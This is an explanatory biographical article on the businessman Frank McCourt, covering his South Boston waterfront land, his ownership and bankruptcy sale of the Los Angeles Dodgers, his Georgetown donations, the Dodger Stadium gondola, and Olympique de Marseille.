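# Frank McCourt's career: from Boston real estate and the Los Angeles Dodgers to Project Liberty

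## Who is Frank McCourt, and how did he make his money in Boston?

Frank H. McCourt Jr., born in Boston in August 1953, is an American property developer and sports owner. He is not the Frank McCourt who wrote the memoir *Angela's Ashes*. He owned the Los Angeles Dodgers from 2004 to 2012, bought the French football club Olympique de Marseille in 2016, and gave the money to found Georgetown University's McCourt School of Public Policy. Since 2021 he has led Project Liberty, a campaign to give people control of their online data, now including what they tell AI systems. His fortune began with one piece of land, a disused rail yard on the South Boston waterfront. He spent about 14 years fighting for clear title to it, ran it mostly as parking lots, and then borrowed against it to buy the Dodgers.

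Frank McCourt's great-grandfather John McCourt, an Irish immigrant, started a road-building firm in Boston in 1893, according to *The History of McCourt*, a timeline from McCourt Global, the family company through which McCourt now holds his businesses. His grandfather Francis ran the firm next and in 1947 became part-owner of the Boston Braves, then the city's other major league baseball team. McCourt's father moved the firm from roads into general contracting. The Los Angeles Times' *A Victory Lap for McCourt in Boston* noted that the family company helped build the elevated freeway through downtown Boston and, decades later, the tunnel that replaced it.

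McCourt grew up in the Boston suburb of Watertown, one of seven children, and graduated from Georgetown with an economics degree in 1975. His relatives expected him to make his career in the family firm. According to *Frank and Jamie McCourt Sooooo Love L.A* (Jordan, 2006), he set up on his own instead, with his father's blessing. He founded the McCourt Company in 1977 as a developer, which finds the land and money for a project and takes the profit or loss, rather than a contractor, which builds on someone else's land for a fee.

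His start was shaky. He ran out of money on an early project, converting an olive oil factory into condominiums, and the residents sued to make him finish the hallway floors and the elevator. That story comes from LA Weekly, which interviewed several of his former partners in 2010. They had fallen out with him and he declined to be interviewed, so the account is one-sided, but it is by far the most detailed one of these years. McCourt has counted Union Wharf, a harborside condominium project he built with two older developers, Jim Craig and Austin Heath, among his first successes. But Craig and another investor, Mahmoud Ketabi, told the paper that McCourt never produced the $245,000 he was supposed to put in, and that Ketabi had to find the money at the last minute.

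### The rail yard

McCourt made his most important deal with the same partners. The bankrupt Penn Central Railroad wanted to get rid of an old train yard, with a few decrepit buildings on it, across the channel from downtown. McCourt agreed to a price of $3.5 million in 1977, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Dodgers' Buyer Covering All the Bases*; LA Weekly dates the agreement to 1978. Sources put the site at 23 to 25 acres, most often 24.

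The partners at first held an option, which gave them the right but not the obligation to buy the land for $3.5 million by December 31, 1980. McCourt put in $300,000 of equity, while Craig and Heath brought the experience. Heath says he Found the site. None of them had the $3.5 million, and banks did not want to lend on land that would take years to develop. After a couple of years, Craig and Heath wanted to sell the option to a bigger developer and take their profit, but McCourt wanted the land and fired them.

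They sued, and the two sides agreed to a truce. McCourt had until December 15, 1980 to find the money, or Craig and Heath could sell. That day he said he had it, but they disputed this and promptly agreed to sell to Cabot, Cabot & Forbes, a large New England property firm.

McCourt had meanwhile made the site much more attractive by having the buildings demolished and the ground cleared and graded, with Penn Central's permission. Anyone in a harbor-view office could now see a large flat site five minutes' walk from the financial district, and some of the biggest names in real estate offered to buy him out or become his partner. The closing took place in a Boston law office on New Year's Eve. An eyewitness told the Los Angeles Times that a rival developer lunged across the conference table at McCourt and threatened to throw him out of a window.

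Under the terms reached that day, according to LA Weekly, Cabot paid $1.6 million for the option and bought the land from Penn Central. McCourt received a new option to buy the land from Cabot by April 2, 1981, for what Cabot had paid plus $3 million. The famous $3.5 million was therefore the price Cabot paid the railroad. If Cabot's cost included the option, McCourt's price was about $8.1 million, which fits the "less than $8.5 million" that *McCourt Gives Up Land* in the Los Angeles Times later reported for most of the site.

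The night before the new option expired, David Chase, a Connecticut developer, offered to lend McCourt $9 million. Cabot then tried to avoid receiving the letter exercising the option. Its mail room returned one copy unopened, and a secretary refused another and threw it on the hallway floor. At 10:30 p.m. on the last day, 90 minutes before the deadline, McCourt's lawyer persuaded a security guard to unlock the office and left the letter on a desk. Cabot still refused to acknowledge it, so McCourt sued, and a judge ruled for him in January 1987.

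McCourt still had to settle with his own backers. Chase claimed a third of the land in return for his investment, and his partner Olympia & York, the Reichmann family's Toronto company, claimed another third. McCourt argued that both had forfeited their shares by abandoning the Cabot lawsuit during its six years in court. Olympia & York went bankrupt in the middle of the trial in 1992 and had to settle on terms that suited McCourt. Chase says he got pennies on the dollar. By 1994 McCourt had clear title to the land.

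### Parking and highway money

Cabot had turned the yard into a parking lot while it held the land, and McCourt expanded the business. LA Weekly reported that by 2004 it was making almost $4 million a year in profit. McCourt Global's timeline puts the number of spaces at nearly 3,000, while *South Boston Parking Freeze* (2003), an inventory by the city's Air Pollution Control Commission, which caps parking in the area, lists 3,334.

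The larger sums came from the state. Massachusetts wanted part of McCourt's land for the Big Dig, a $14 billion project to put Boston's central highway underground. Starting in 1991, the highway department borrowed 12 acres for up to eight years and took another seven in exchange for other parcels. It paid him about $30 million. He sued for more, arguing that lost parking revenue and delays to his building plans had cost him as much as $140 million, and in 1997 the state agreed to pay another $57.5 million.

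That makes $87.5 million, in line with the "nearly $90 million" in the Los Angeles Times and the roughly $86 million in The Real Deal's *Frank McCourt's new ballgame*. McCourt also agreed to pay $25 million toward an underground bus station, which left him $62.5 million, more than seven times what the land had cost him. He also got most of the land back, with new streets laid out around it. The state had borrowed the acres as a staging area for a tunnel but never used most of them for that purpose. At a Senate hearing in 2000, John McCain called the payment "a very nice windfall."

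### Baltimore, South Portland and the Red Sox

McCourt also built elsewhere, and his company's first ground-up project, a 158-unit condominium called Edgewater, sold out within a week in 1985, according to McCourt Global. Two bigger ventures outside Boston went badly.

McCourt began developing a 55-acre waterfront site next to an oil terminal in South Portland, Maine. Bergstein's *The Waterfront South Portland's Shell Game*, written during construction, described the first phase as an eight-story block of 154 condominiums and 20 townhouses, with a "village" to follow. A company vice president expected to be there for 10 to 12 years. The president of the pipeline company next door warned the city council that new residents would eventually tire of the smells and the tankers and vote to end the industrial zoning. McCourt finished the condominiums and a marina before grassroots opposition and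 a slowing economy stopped him, and he let his options on the rest of the land expire at a loss. A former town manager told the Los Angeles Times that McCourt never lost his image as a big shot from Boston.

McCourt also refurbished a large building in Baltimore's Inner Harbor and in 1989 opened several restaurants and nightclubs in it. They closed nine months later amid friction with the entertainment firm he had hired to run them. He and his investors lost $30 million.

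In 2001 McCourt tried to buy the Boston Red Sox with a bid that depended on his South Boston land, where he planned to build a ballpark to replace the old and much-loved Fenway Park. He presented drawings at neighborhood meetings, and even some skeptics gave him credit for attending. The Boston Herald nicknamed him "Ballpark Frank." Palmer (2003) reported in the Boston Globe that neighborhood activists, Fenway fans and many politicians disliked the plan. The mayor, Thomas Menino, had backed a different ballpark next to Fenway. McCourt dropped out a week before the team was sold to a group led by the investor John Henry, who wanted to renovate Fenway, according to *Red Sox Sold for 660 Mil Renovation of Fenway Most Likely Scenario* (2001).

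Ten years after McCourt's bid for the Red Sox, a columnist for the Boston trade paper Banker & Tradesman argued that it was really a real estate scheme, and that he had come closer to buying the team than anyone realized. The first claim is hard to dispute, since the ballpark was a condition of the bid. The second is a judgment made in hindsight, based on McCourt's later purchase of the Dodgers with the same assets, which is weak evidence of how the sellers of the Red Sox saw him.

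### Why he built so little on the waterfront

By then Boston had come to see McCourt as a man who announced plans for his land but used it for parking. Over the years he had proposed offices, housing, shops, the ballpark, and a grand boulevard around a domed transit station. A neighboring restaurant owner, who had feuded with him over towed cars, compared him to a surfer who plants his board in the sand, waits for the big wave and never goes in. Menino was impatient with him too. *McCourt Negotiating with News America on Waterfront Land Sale* (2006) reported that in January 2006 the city told McCourt it would not renew his parking permits when they ran out in three years. The city had used a similar threat the year before to help push the owners of the adjacent Fan Pier site into selling.

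McCourt answered that he would rather do nothing than build something bad. "I'm not a developer. I'm a vintner," he told Jordan, and said he had turned down many projects that would only have made money. He later told The Real Deal that he had contributed by cleaning up the land and then methodically making the case that the area could be Boston's next great district. Vivien Li, who ran the Boston Harbor Association, was kinder than most when he left, saying he had shared in a vision for the area, whether or not one agreed with him.

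In McCourt's partial defense, he could have built freely across the whole site for only about seven years, though he and others in Boston talk of 25 years of parking lots. He had no clear title before 1994, and the state had the use of half the site for up to eight years from 1991. Seven years is still long enough to get permits, and the land had none when he gave it up. Clearing the yard took real work, and he did it early. But most of the district's later value came from public spending. His own broker, quoted by Palmer, put it at "a couple of billion dollars' worth" of tunnel, transit line and streets, with an $800 million convention center on top.

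*Our Founding Donor*, a biography from Georgetown's McCourt School of Public Policy, overstates McCourt's role by listing the development of Boston's Seaport among his initiatives. In August 2008, more than two years after McCourt had left, the Massachusetts Executive Office of Energy and Environmental Affairs' *Draft Record of Decision* (2008) described the site as paid parking lots with permits for 3,647 spaces. The 19 buildings planned for the site were other people's projects.

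### Borrowing against the land

In 2003, when McCourt agreed to buy the Dodgers for a reported $430 million, he owned valuable land but was short of cash. A Boston broker valued his waterfront site at $200 million. Rather than sell it, McCourt pledged it as collateral for a loan from the team's seller, Rupert Murdoch's News Corp. If he failed to repay, News Corp. could take the land or force its sale.

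Some reports put the loan at $125 million and others at $145 million. *McCourt Reportedly Selling S. Boston Site* (Palmer, 2006) attributes the difference to interest. McCourt had borrowed $125 million, and by February 2006, when repayment was due, he also owed about $20 million in interest. He had spent two years looking for a buyer or partner for the land without closing a deal. With the debt falling due and the city threatening his permits, he handed the site to News Corp., which cleared what he owed on the Dodgers.

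News Corp. sold the land later that year for $203.7 million to the developer John Hynes's firm Gale International and Morgan Stanley. According to the Los Angeles Times, besides the $145 million debt, News Corp. had taken over a separate $36 million loan secured on the land and about $22 million that McCourt had agreed to pay for an adjacent parcel. These add up to $203 million, so News Corp. roughly broke even and McCourt got close to the full market price. The sale price was about 25 times the roughly $8.1 million fixed in 1981, a gain of around 14 percent a year over 25 years, before counting parking profits, the state's money or legal costs.

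## What happened while he owned the Dodgers?

McCourt took over the Dodgers in February 2004 and sold them in May 2012. The team reached the playoffs four times in those years, but by the spring of 2011 he needed a loan to pay the players. Major League Baseball appointed a supervisor to oversee the club, and McCourt took it into bankruptcy. He then sold it for more than anyone had ever paid for a sports team.

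### The purchase

Fox, the News Corp. subsidiary that owned the team, announced a "gross purchase price" of $430 million and agreed to pay back $50 million of it over two years, according to HispanicAd's *LA Dodgers Sold* (2004). The Los Angeles Times' *McCourt to Give Land to Fox* (2006) put the price at $421 million and also treated the $50 million as a rebate. The net cost was therefore between $371 million and $380 million.

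McCourt's purchase included the team, Dodger Stadium and the land around it at Chavez Ravine. Reported figures for the acreage range from 250 to 300. One of McCourt's lawyers said in *Dodger Stadium Parking Area Sells to JV for $150M* (2012) that 15 acres were under the stadium and 260 were parking.

He borrowed nearly all of the money. Baseball Prospectus counted $196 million from News Corp. and $225 million through Bank of America, which together make up the whole $421 million. The first figure is higher than the loan secured on his Boston land, and probably includes the $50 million rebate. McCourt told Jordan in 2006 that he had put in $250 million of his own cash, more than any baseball owner ever. But his own lawyer, Steve Susman, said at the 2010 divorce trial that McCourt had put in "not a penny," according to the Los Angeles Times' *The McCourts and the Dodgers*. Susman's version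 fits the loan figures better. McCourt did eventually pay for part of the team by giving up the Boston land, but that cleared debts and did not bring in $250 million in cash.

McCourt's first proposal had trouble meeting baseball's limit on how much debt an owner could take on. During the final talks, News Corp. agreed to stay on as what McCourt called "a very minor, noncontrolling partner." Palmer (2004) reported in *Baseball owners OK McCourt deal* that this brought the deal within the limit, and the 30 owners approved it unanimously.

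Their reasons had as much to do with the seller as the buyer. Fox had bought the team in 1998 to stop ESPN from setting up a regional sports network in Southern California, and had lost about $40 million a year on it. Fox, also one of baseball's main broadcasters, wanted to sell the team but keep the television rights. A member of the league's executive council told the Los Angeles Times, in *Broad's Offer Stays on Bench*, that Murdoch's people wanted the sale done, which was "an important consideration." Eli Broad, a Los Angeles billionaire, had offered the same $430 million if McCourt's deal fell through, but his letter came late and, if anything, seemed to increase support for McCourt.

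The same owner saw no problem with a buyer who borrowed everything. "If he didn't have the collateral he wouldn't be getting the loans," he said. That was a fair answer about the purchase price, but it didn't address how McCourt, whose wealth was tied up in mortgaged parking lots, would cover the running costs of a team that lost money.

### The team and its revenue

At first things went well. The Dodgers won 93 games and their division in 2004, their first division title since 1995. They lost 91 games the next year, but returned to the playoffs in 2006, and in 2008 and 2009 they lost in the round before the World Series. McCourt spent about $150 million on the stadium, replacing all 56,000 seats, and raised ticket prices. He told reporters in 2006 that the club had stopped losing money, thanks to a better television contract, more advertising in the stadium and new premium seats.

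He also split the business into separate companies for the team, the stadium and the land. Under an arrangement with one of them, Blue Land Co., the Dodgers paid $14 million a year in rent to play in Dodger Stadium. Another, Dodger Tickets LLC, took about the first $32 million of ticket revenue each year for purposes other than baseball. That was roughly a third of total ticket revenue, which ran between $88 million and $111 million from 2006 to 2009. Bud Selig, the commissioner of baseball, approved the ticket company in 2005. He acknowledged this in a letter that the Los Angeles Times found in court papers and described in *Dodgers' Fox deal assailed by league in court papers* (2011).

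In early 2006, after McCourt gave up the Boston land, the club owed other lenders about $250 million. By June 2011, according to Selig's letter, McCourt and his companies owed more than $550 million. Some of the borrowing was for the family. McCourt's finance manager warned him that borrowing from the Dodgers to buy a second house in Malibu, for $19 million, was "something I think we should try very hard to avoid," but McCourt still bought the house.

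### Who owned the club?

Frank and Jamie McCourt announced their separation in October 2009. He fired her as the Dodgers' chief executive that month, and she filed for divorce. California law treats most of what a couple acquires during a marriage as community property, which they share equally, so she claimed half the team.

In response, McCourt cited an agreement the couple had signed in Massachusetts in March 2004, just after the purchase, to put their houses in her name, out of reach of his business creditors. He said it also made him sole owner of the Dodgers. But because of a lawyer's error, they had signed two conflicting versions, only one of which gave him the team, and both McCourts admitted that they had not read the agreement. On December 7, 2010, after an 11-day trial, Judge Scott Gordon threw it out because the couple had never agreed on what it meant, according to Fox Sports'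 *Judge rules against Frank McCourt claim* (2010).

The ruling did not make Jamie McCourt a co-owner. Frank McCourt's lawyers said they would now argue that he owned the team because he alone held legal title, and Gordon left that question for later. In the meantime, Frank could not bring in an investor or sign a long television contract without risking a challenge from Jamie.

### The takeover and the television deal

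By then McCourt was short of cash. He reported only $264,000 in liquid assets at the end of 2010, and in April 2011 he took a $30 million loan from Fox to make the season's first payroll. On April 20 Selig cited "deep concerns" about the club's finances and announced that he would appoint a representative to oversee its business and daily operations, as Sports Business Daily reported in *MLB Strips McCourt Of Control, Assumes Day-To-Day Operations Of Dodgers* (2011). Three weeks earlier, on opening day, attackers had critically injured a fan named Bryan Stow in the stadium parking lot. The league blamed poor security, and McCourt accused Selig of exaggerating the problem to drive him out. Attendance fell 18 percent that season.

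McCourt was relying on a new 17-year television contract with Fox, which would pay $385 million up front. On June 17 he and Jamie McCourt reached a divorce settlement that depended on the contract. They agreed to a one-day trial over who owned the team, and she agreed not to challenge the contract. Judge Gordon wrote in his order that the contract was in the Dodgers' best interests and should go through immediately, Sports Business Daily (2011) reported.

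Selig vetoed the TV contract three days later, which also voided the McCourts' divorce settlement. The league had wanted all the upfront money to go to the team, but the settlement set aside up to $173.5 million for the McCourts and their lawyers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bud Selig rejects Dodgers TV contract, nullifying McCourt divorce deal*. Susman replied that more than $200 million would still have gone to the team. Selig also objected to the debt, which he said would rise above $900 million with only the club's revenue to pay it off.

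Selig also objected that McCourt was selling too cheaply. The existing contract ran until the end of the 2013 season and barred the Dodgers from talking to anyone but Fox until November 30, 2012. By waiting, the team could take bids from several networks or start its own, but if it needed money at once, it had to take what Fox offered. McCourt had apparently seen this himself. Selig's letter cited the club's assistant treasurer, who testified that McCourt had warned two years earlier that signing with Fox ahead of time would "hamstring the business."

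McCourt valued the contract at about $3 billion, or $176 million a year, while the league valued it at $1.7 billion, or $100 million a year. In 2013 the new owners signed a 25-year contract with Time Warner Cable for $8.35 billion, or $334 million a year, according to Weil's *MLB, McCourt and Magic* (2016), a law firm's review of the case. Selig was therefore right that waiting would bring in more money, though McCourt might not have been able to wait two years.

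### The bankruptcy

On June 27, 2011, a week after the veto and days before the next payroll, the Dodgers filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a US business keep operating under court supervision while it deals with its debts. In its filing, the club blamed the veto, the drop in attendance and more than $20 million in deferred pay owed to players.

The Dodgers needed money to finish the season. McCourt had arranged a $150 million loan from the hedge fund firm Highbridge, secured on all the club's assets. It carried an opening fee of $5.25 million and another $4.5 million due at the end. The league offered to lend at a lower interest rate, with no fees and no security. McCourt refused to negotiate because he thought the league would use its loan to take the team.

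Kevin Gross, the bankruptcy judge in Delaware, rejected the Highbridge loan on July 22. US law allows a bankrupt company to borrow against its assets only if it cannot get an unsecured loan, and Gross (2011) found that the Dodgers had not tried to get one. He also required the club to prove that the loan was entirely fair. Courts normally defer to a company's business judgment, but McCourt had a conflict of interest because he would have personally owed Highbridge $5.25 million if the club had not asked the court to approve its loan. The club could not prove that the loan was entirely fair when a cheaper one was available.

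The order also gave McCourt some protection. Gross required the league to keep its loan separate from its powers over the club, so that breaking a baseball rule would not put the Dodgers in default. He left the feud between McCourt and Selig for "a later, more appropriate day."

In September McCourt asked the court to let him sell the television rights, and the league asked it to order the sale of the team. Gross sent them to a mediator. On October 11, during those talks, McCourt settled with Jamie McCourt again. She gave up all claims to the Dodgers in return for $131 million in cash and about $50 million in real estate and other property. No court ever decided whether she had owned half the team, as the California Court of Appeal noted in *Marriage of McCourt* (2015).

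That decision arose from her attempt to undo the settlement after she learned the sale price. She said her former husband had led her to believe that the team and its land were worth only $300 million after debts. The trial judge did not believe her, because she had told the court several times that the team and land were worth more than $1 billion, and the appeal judges upheld his ruling. In their view, she had chosen a guaranteed payment over a gamble on the team's sale price.

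On November 2, 2011, McCourt and the league announced that he would sell the club by April 30, 2012, the day his payment to Jamie McCourt was due. The Los Angeles Times (2011) reported that, in return, the league would stop contesting his efforts to sell the television rights and would let him keep the parking lots if he gave the new owner a long lease.

### The $189 million

Shortly before that agreement, the league told the court that McCourt had taken $189.16 million out of the club, and called it "looting." According to the Los Angeles Times' *MLB accuses Frank McCourt of 'looting' $189 million from Dodgers*, the total had three parts:

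| What the league alleged | Amount |
|---|---|
| Parking revenue channeled through Blue Land Co. | $73 million |
| Team revenue used to pay personal debts | $61.16 million |
| Personal distributions from team revenue | $55 million |

McCourt's lawyers had put his distributions from the Dodgers at less than $30 million. They also noted that Selig earned nearly $20 million a year from baseball, as Shaikin reported in *Frank McCourt to Bud Selig*. Much of the gap depends on what counts as the Dodgers. The lawyers reached their figure by treating the team, the stadium and the land as separate businesses, so money taken from one did not count as taken from another, while the league treated all three as one club.

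McCourt also said that Selig had approved the structure, and Selig's letter confirms that he approved at least the part involving the ticket company. The league replied that McCourt had misled Selig about some of the arrangements and hidden others. Selig's approval of the companies did not necessarily mean he approved of everything McCourt did with the money. Still, Selig had agreed to let about a third of the ticket revenue go to purposes other than baseball, and he objected strongly only when the club ran short.

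McCourt blamed the shortage on the veto. The Fox money would probably have kept the club out of bankruptcy in 2011, but he was already borrowing to make payroll two months before Selig turned the deal down. He had been pressing for approval for months by then, so the delay may have made things worse, but it does not explain debt of more than $550 million. Two years later he told The Real Deal that he would have made different decisions had he known the league would block a $7 billion media deal. That figure was more than twice the value he had given for the Fox contract in 2011.

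No court ruled on any of this. In *In re Los Angeles Dodgers LLC*, a December 2011 opinion from the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware, Gross wrote that he had "never taken evidence" on whether McCourt's spending and divorce had caused the bankruptcy, and he made no finding on whether the club had filed in good faith. The agreement to sell had ended the fight with the league before a trial, so the $189 million and McCourt's charge that Selig acted in bad faith both remain allegations.

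### The sale

Guggenheim Baseball Management, a group led by the financier Mark Walter that included the retired basketball star Magic Johnson, first bid $1.4 billion, in January 2012. By late March it had agreed to pay $2.15 billion: $2 billion for the team and stadium, and $150 million for half of the surrounding land. The previous record price for a North American team was $1.1 billion, for the Miami Dolphins in 2009, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Magic Johnson rides to Dodgers rescue*. The sale closed on May 1.

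McCourt kept the other half of the land through a joint venture with Guggenheim. He also kept half the rent that the team pays for the parking lots, and his share started at $7 million a year. He had the right to sell his half of the land to Guggenheim for another $150 million. Guggenheim had tried to keep these terms private, but the Los Angeles Times published them in *Financial Benefits Received by Frank McCourt in Dodgers Sale*. Selig said at the closing that he was glad the "unbecoming events" were over. In a column quoted by Sports Business Daily (2012), Bill Shaikin pointed out that Selig did not mention that the league had approved McCourt as a buyer in 2004, or that it had now approved the deal that let McCourt keep half the lots.

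The bankrupt club could fetch a record price because, although it was short of cash, it owned valuable television rights that would come free after the 2013 season. Networks were paying more for live sports every year, and baseball was especially useful to regional sports channels because it fills the summer, when few other sports are in season. In 2011 McCourt's advisers had valued a Dodgers-owned channel at $1.5 billion. In his own financial statement, he valued the team, stadium and land at $860 million without the channel. The two figures add up to $2.36 billion, close to the $2.3 billion at which Blackstone's *Guggenheim Baseball Management Acquires Los Angeles Dodgers* (2012) valued the whole deal, including McCourt's half of the land.

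McCourt had wanted to line up a new television contract before the sale. His banker at Blackstone, which managed the sale, compared the team to an office building that sells for more when it is full of tenants. Gross agreed in December 2011 to let him start early, but ten days later a higher court, the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware, put that on hold in *In re Los Angeles Dodgers LLC* (2011) because Fox was likely to win its appeal. The club then sold for a record price without a new contract. McCourt had lost the team because of Selig's veto, but the veto also left the buyers free to make their own television deal, and they paid him for that chance.

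McCourt's profit was less than the $1.7 billion difference between the purchase and sale prices. Of the $2 billion for the team and stadium, $412 million was debt that Guggenheim took over, leaving $1.588 billion in cash. Ballpark Digest's *McCourt's profit on Dodgers ownership* subtracted another $173 million in debt, $200 million in taxes and the $131 million payment to Jamie McCourt, which left roughly $1 billion after bankruptcy fees. Court papers from the later divorce dispute put his gain at $1.278 billion after taxes and the debt Guggenheim assumed, according to NBC Sports' *Frank McCourt turned a $1.278 billion profit on the sale*. If that figure was calculated before the payment to Jamie, he was left with about $1.15 billion. A full calculation would also subtract the value of the Boston land he gave up to pay for the team and add whatever he took out of the club over eight years,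 an amount he and the league never agreed on.

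## What did he do with the proceeds of the Dodgers sale?

The Dodgers sale left McCourt with between $1 billion and $1.15 billion. According to published figures, his largest expense since then has been Olympique de Marseille, the French football club he bought in 2016 and has supported with about $800 million. He also gave Georgetown University $200 million. His return to real estate cost him less because Guggenheim, which had just bought the Dodgers from him, provided much of the capital.

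### Property with Guggenheim's money

McCourt formed McCourt Global in 2007 with his sons Drew and Travis. The company works in real estate, sports, technology, media and investment, according to McCourt Global's *About Frank H. McCourt, Jr*. In 2023 he became executive chairman and handed the chief executive's job to Shéhérazade Semsar-de Boisséson, who had run Politico's European edition.

The property arm, McCourt Partners, began as a joint venture with Guggenheim. Under terms The Real Deal reported in 2013, Guggenheim contributed the 260 acres around Dodger Stadium and another $400 million of equity. McCourt found the deals and managed the venture for a fee of about $5.5 million in the first year, and Guggenheim had the final say on each deal. Profits from the stadium parking would stay in the venture until it sold the land, when the two sides would split the proceeds evenly. McCourt's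 half of the parking rent therefore seems to have built up in the venture instead of being paid to him each year. He could also buy back parts of the land, at an agreed price, for sports-related businesses.

The terms were generous for someone who had needed a loan to pay his players in 2011. He kept his interest in the land and gained $400 million to invest without borrowing against his own property, which he had done to buy the Dodgers.

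McCourt moved to New York, where he bought a $50 million apartment on Fifth Avenue. In August 2013 the venture paid $167 million for a vacant site at 356 Tenth Avenue, on Manhattan's Far West Side. The sellers had bought it for $42 million two years earlier. One of them, Jeffrey Katz of Sherwood Equities, who had an interest in defending the price, said that McCourt had paid the market rate and that Katz's group had bought at a steep discount, before construction began at the nearby Hudson Yards development.

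McCourt planned a 730,000-square-foot tower with condominiums at the top, shops at the bottom and either offices or a hotel in between. By May 2025 the plan had changed to a commercial high-rise with a direct link to the High Line, the elevated park, according to McCourt Global's *McCourt Real Estate*, which gives the address as 360 Tenth Avenue. Nearly 12 years after the purchase, the company was still describing much of the project in the future tense, a pattern similar to that of his earlier plans in South Boston.

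Elsewhere he has mostly worked with local partners. The Stage, in London, combines homes and commercial space with more than an acre of public space around the ruins of the Curtain Theatre, an Elizabethan playhouse. In Dallas, McCourt Partners and HN Capital Partners hold 40 acres in the Design District, where they want to keep the furniture and design showrooms and add housing and workplaces. In Henderson, Nevada, McCourt Partners joined a Las Vegas developer to build 244 apartments. The firm also lends to other property owners. It says its team has worked on more than 30 million square feet of projects, but that figure may include work they did for earlier employers.

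### The gondola and the stadium land

McCourt still has an ownership interest in the parking lots at Dodger Stadium. In 2018 he proposed an aerial gondola to carry people there from Union Station, the city's main rail hub. The 1.2-mile line would stop once, beside Chinatown's Metro station and Los Angeles State Historic Park. It would cost about $500 million, take seven minutes end to end and carry up to 5,000 people an hour in each direction. It could bring about 10,000 fans to the stadium in the two hours before a game, less than a fifth of the stadium's capacity.

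Because the cables would cross the state park, McCourt's company needed the state to change the park's general plan, which did not allow transportation uses. On December 2, 2026, after a long hearing, the State Park and Recreation Commission voted 4 to 3 to change the plan, as Sharp reported in *State Parks Commission signs off on Dodger Stadium Gondola* (2026). Parks staff, who had supported the change, calculated that the station would take up 2,195 square feet at ground level, or 0.16 percent of the 32-acre park, though cabins would pass over nearly 1.4 acres. Opponents called the gondola a "vanity" project that would spoil the park's views and harm its plants and wildlife.

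The vote came after two defeats. In 2025 the California Endowment, a health foundation, and the LA Parks Alliance won a lawsuit that forced the developers to do a further environmental study, including of construction noise. The backers then tried to get the gondola included in a state bill to speed up legal challenges to expensive projects, but a legislator removed it after protests.

McCourt still cannot build the gondola, which needs approval from Caltrans (the state transportation department), the Federal Highway Administration and the city of Los Angeles, according to *State Parks Commission to Vote on Controversial Gondola to Dodger Stadium* (2026). LA Metro, the county transit agency, approved it in 2025, but the City Council has so far opposed it and expects to vote again in 2027. Eunisses Hernandez, whose council district includes the stadium and Chinatown, has fought the plan since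 at least early 2024, when she asked the city to suspend work on it pending a study of other ways to reach the stadium.

McCourt has a financial interest in the gondola beyond any fares. If more fans arrived by gondola, the stadium would need fewer parking spaces, and land with a seven-minute link to Union Station would be worth more to a developer. In 2023 companies affiliated with McCourt Partners also filed plans for several apartment complexes in Chinatown, which the intermediate stop would serve. These interests help explain why a former team owner would spend eight years on the gondola, though they don't make it a bad idea for the city.

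### Georgetown

In September 2013, 16 months after the Dodgers sale closed, Georgetown announced that McCourt had given $100 million to found a school of public policy. McCourt, an alumnus, had served on the university's board for many years. The McCourt School opened that October as Georgetown's ninth school.

Georgetown had been teaching public policy for three decades by then. It began with a certificate program in 1980, later that decade added a master's program with about 15 students, and in 1996 renamed the program the Georgetown Public Policy Institute. McCourt's gift turned the institute into a school named after him.

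He gave a second $100 million in March 2021, half for scholarships and other financial aid and half for faculty and research. McCourt Global describes the gift as putting the school "on a path to becoming tuition-free," but it probably leaves the school far from that goal. If Georgetown invested the whole $50 million for financial aid and spent 5 percent of it a year, it would have $2.5 million annually. That is about $5,000 for each of the school's roughly 500 students, a small part of what a private American university charges.

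The school now has 52 full-time faculty, another 54 research faculty and fellows, five master's programs and an undergraduate degree run jointly with the College of Arts & Sciences. Its research centers include the Massive Data Institute, which uses large data sets to study public policy, and a program on technology policy. In the summer of 2024 the school moved from Georgetown's main campus to 125 E Street NW, near the Capitol, which put everyone in one building for the first time.

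McCourt also gave $45 million to help start The Shed, an arts center in Hudson Yards, close to his Tenth Avenue site.

### Olympique de Marseille

McCourt bought the football club Marseille from Margarita Louis-Dreyfus in October 2016. The price was €45 million according to FootMarseille's *Vente OM*, and about €50 million by other accounts. He promised to invest €200 million over four years and hired Jacques-Henri Eyraud, a former communications director at Euro Disney, as president. In January 2017, McCourt's first transfer window, the club spent about €45 million on players. The team lost the 2018 final of the Europa League, Europe's second-tier club competition.

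Supporters came to detest Eyraud's way of running the club. On February 26, 2021, after months of hostility and protests at the training ground, McCourt replaced him with Pablo Longoria, the sporting director. The club appointed Jorge Sampaoli as coach the same day.

That calmed the revolt but did not fix the finances. Longoria and Medhi Benatia, who later ran the football side with him, spent heavily on players, and McCourt covered the losses. FootMarseille, citing the broadcaster RMC Sport, puts his total spending at about $800 million in ten years, more than three times what he had promised, though over a longer period. For most of the decade, the complaint at Marseille was that his executives wasted the money he put in, whereas Major League Baseball had accused him of taking $189 million out of the Dodgers.

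In June 2026 he changed course. The club's financial results and its hearing before UEFA, European football's governing body, had shocked him, according to Foot01's *OM : McCourt prend une décision historique* (2026). That summer the club got a new president, Stéphane Richard, a new coach, Bruno Genesio, and a new sporting director, Grégory Lorenzi. McCourt demanded the sale of several valuable players to raise cash and cut the wage bill. Genesio had expected a small budget but hoped for some free transfers or loans, and he got no one, as Foot01's *McCourt ne veut plus dépenser un centime à l'OM* (2026) reported in October, by which time the team's results were getting worse.

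Sources disagree about whether McCourt has stopped funding the club altogether. Foot01's *La vente de l’OM arrive, les indices pleuvent* (2026) reported in July that he had decided to do so after failing for years to find a minority investor. Margueritte's *Frank McCourt ne veut pas vendre l’OM* reported that Richard, who works for McCourt, denied this in September and said McCourt had promised to cover the coming season's projected losses. The two accounts are largely compatible, since an owner can cover losses he has already budgeted for and refuse to pay for anything new. That would fit a summer of sales and no signings.

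Richard also said that McCourt was open to partners but was not selling, and that the club had not contacted any investors. But Foot01 pointed out that a minority investor would be paying to cover a shortfall in the club's accounts without gaining control. People in French football who know McCourt told RMC Sport that they think he might sell the whole club. In October, after Jeff Ingram retired as chairman of the supervisory board, McCourt replaced him with Joe Riley. Foot01's *Changement majeur à l'OM, McCourt prépare la vente* (2026) described the appointment as a sign that McCourt was preparing a sale. Ingram's retirement is weak evidence of that, and the club's finances give McCourt reasons both to sell and to wait.

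The club is worth far more than he paid for it, but he has since put in so much that he could still lose money. His $800 million is roughly €700 million, so he would need a price well above that to make a worthwhile profit. Reports of a possible sale have often mentioned €1 billion, but some of RMC Sport's sources say McCourt now knows the club is not worth that much.

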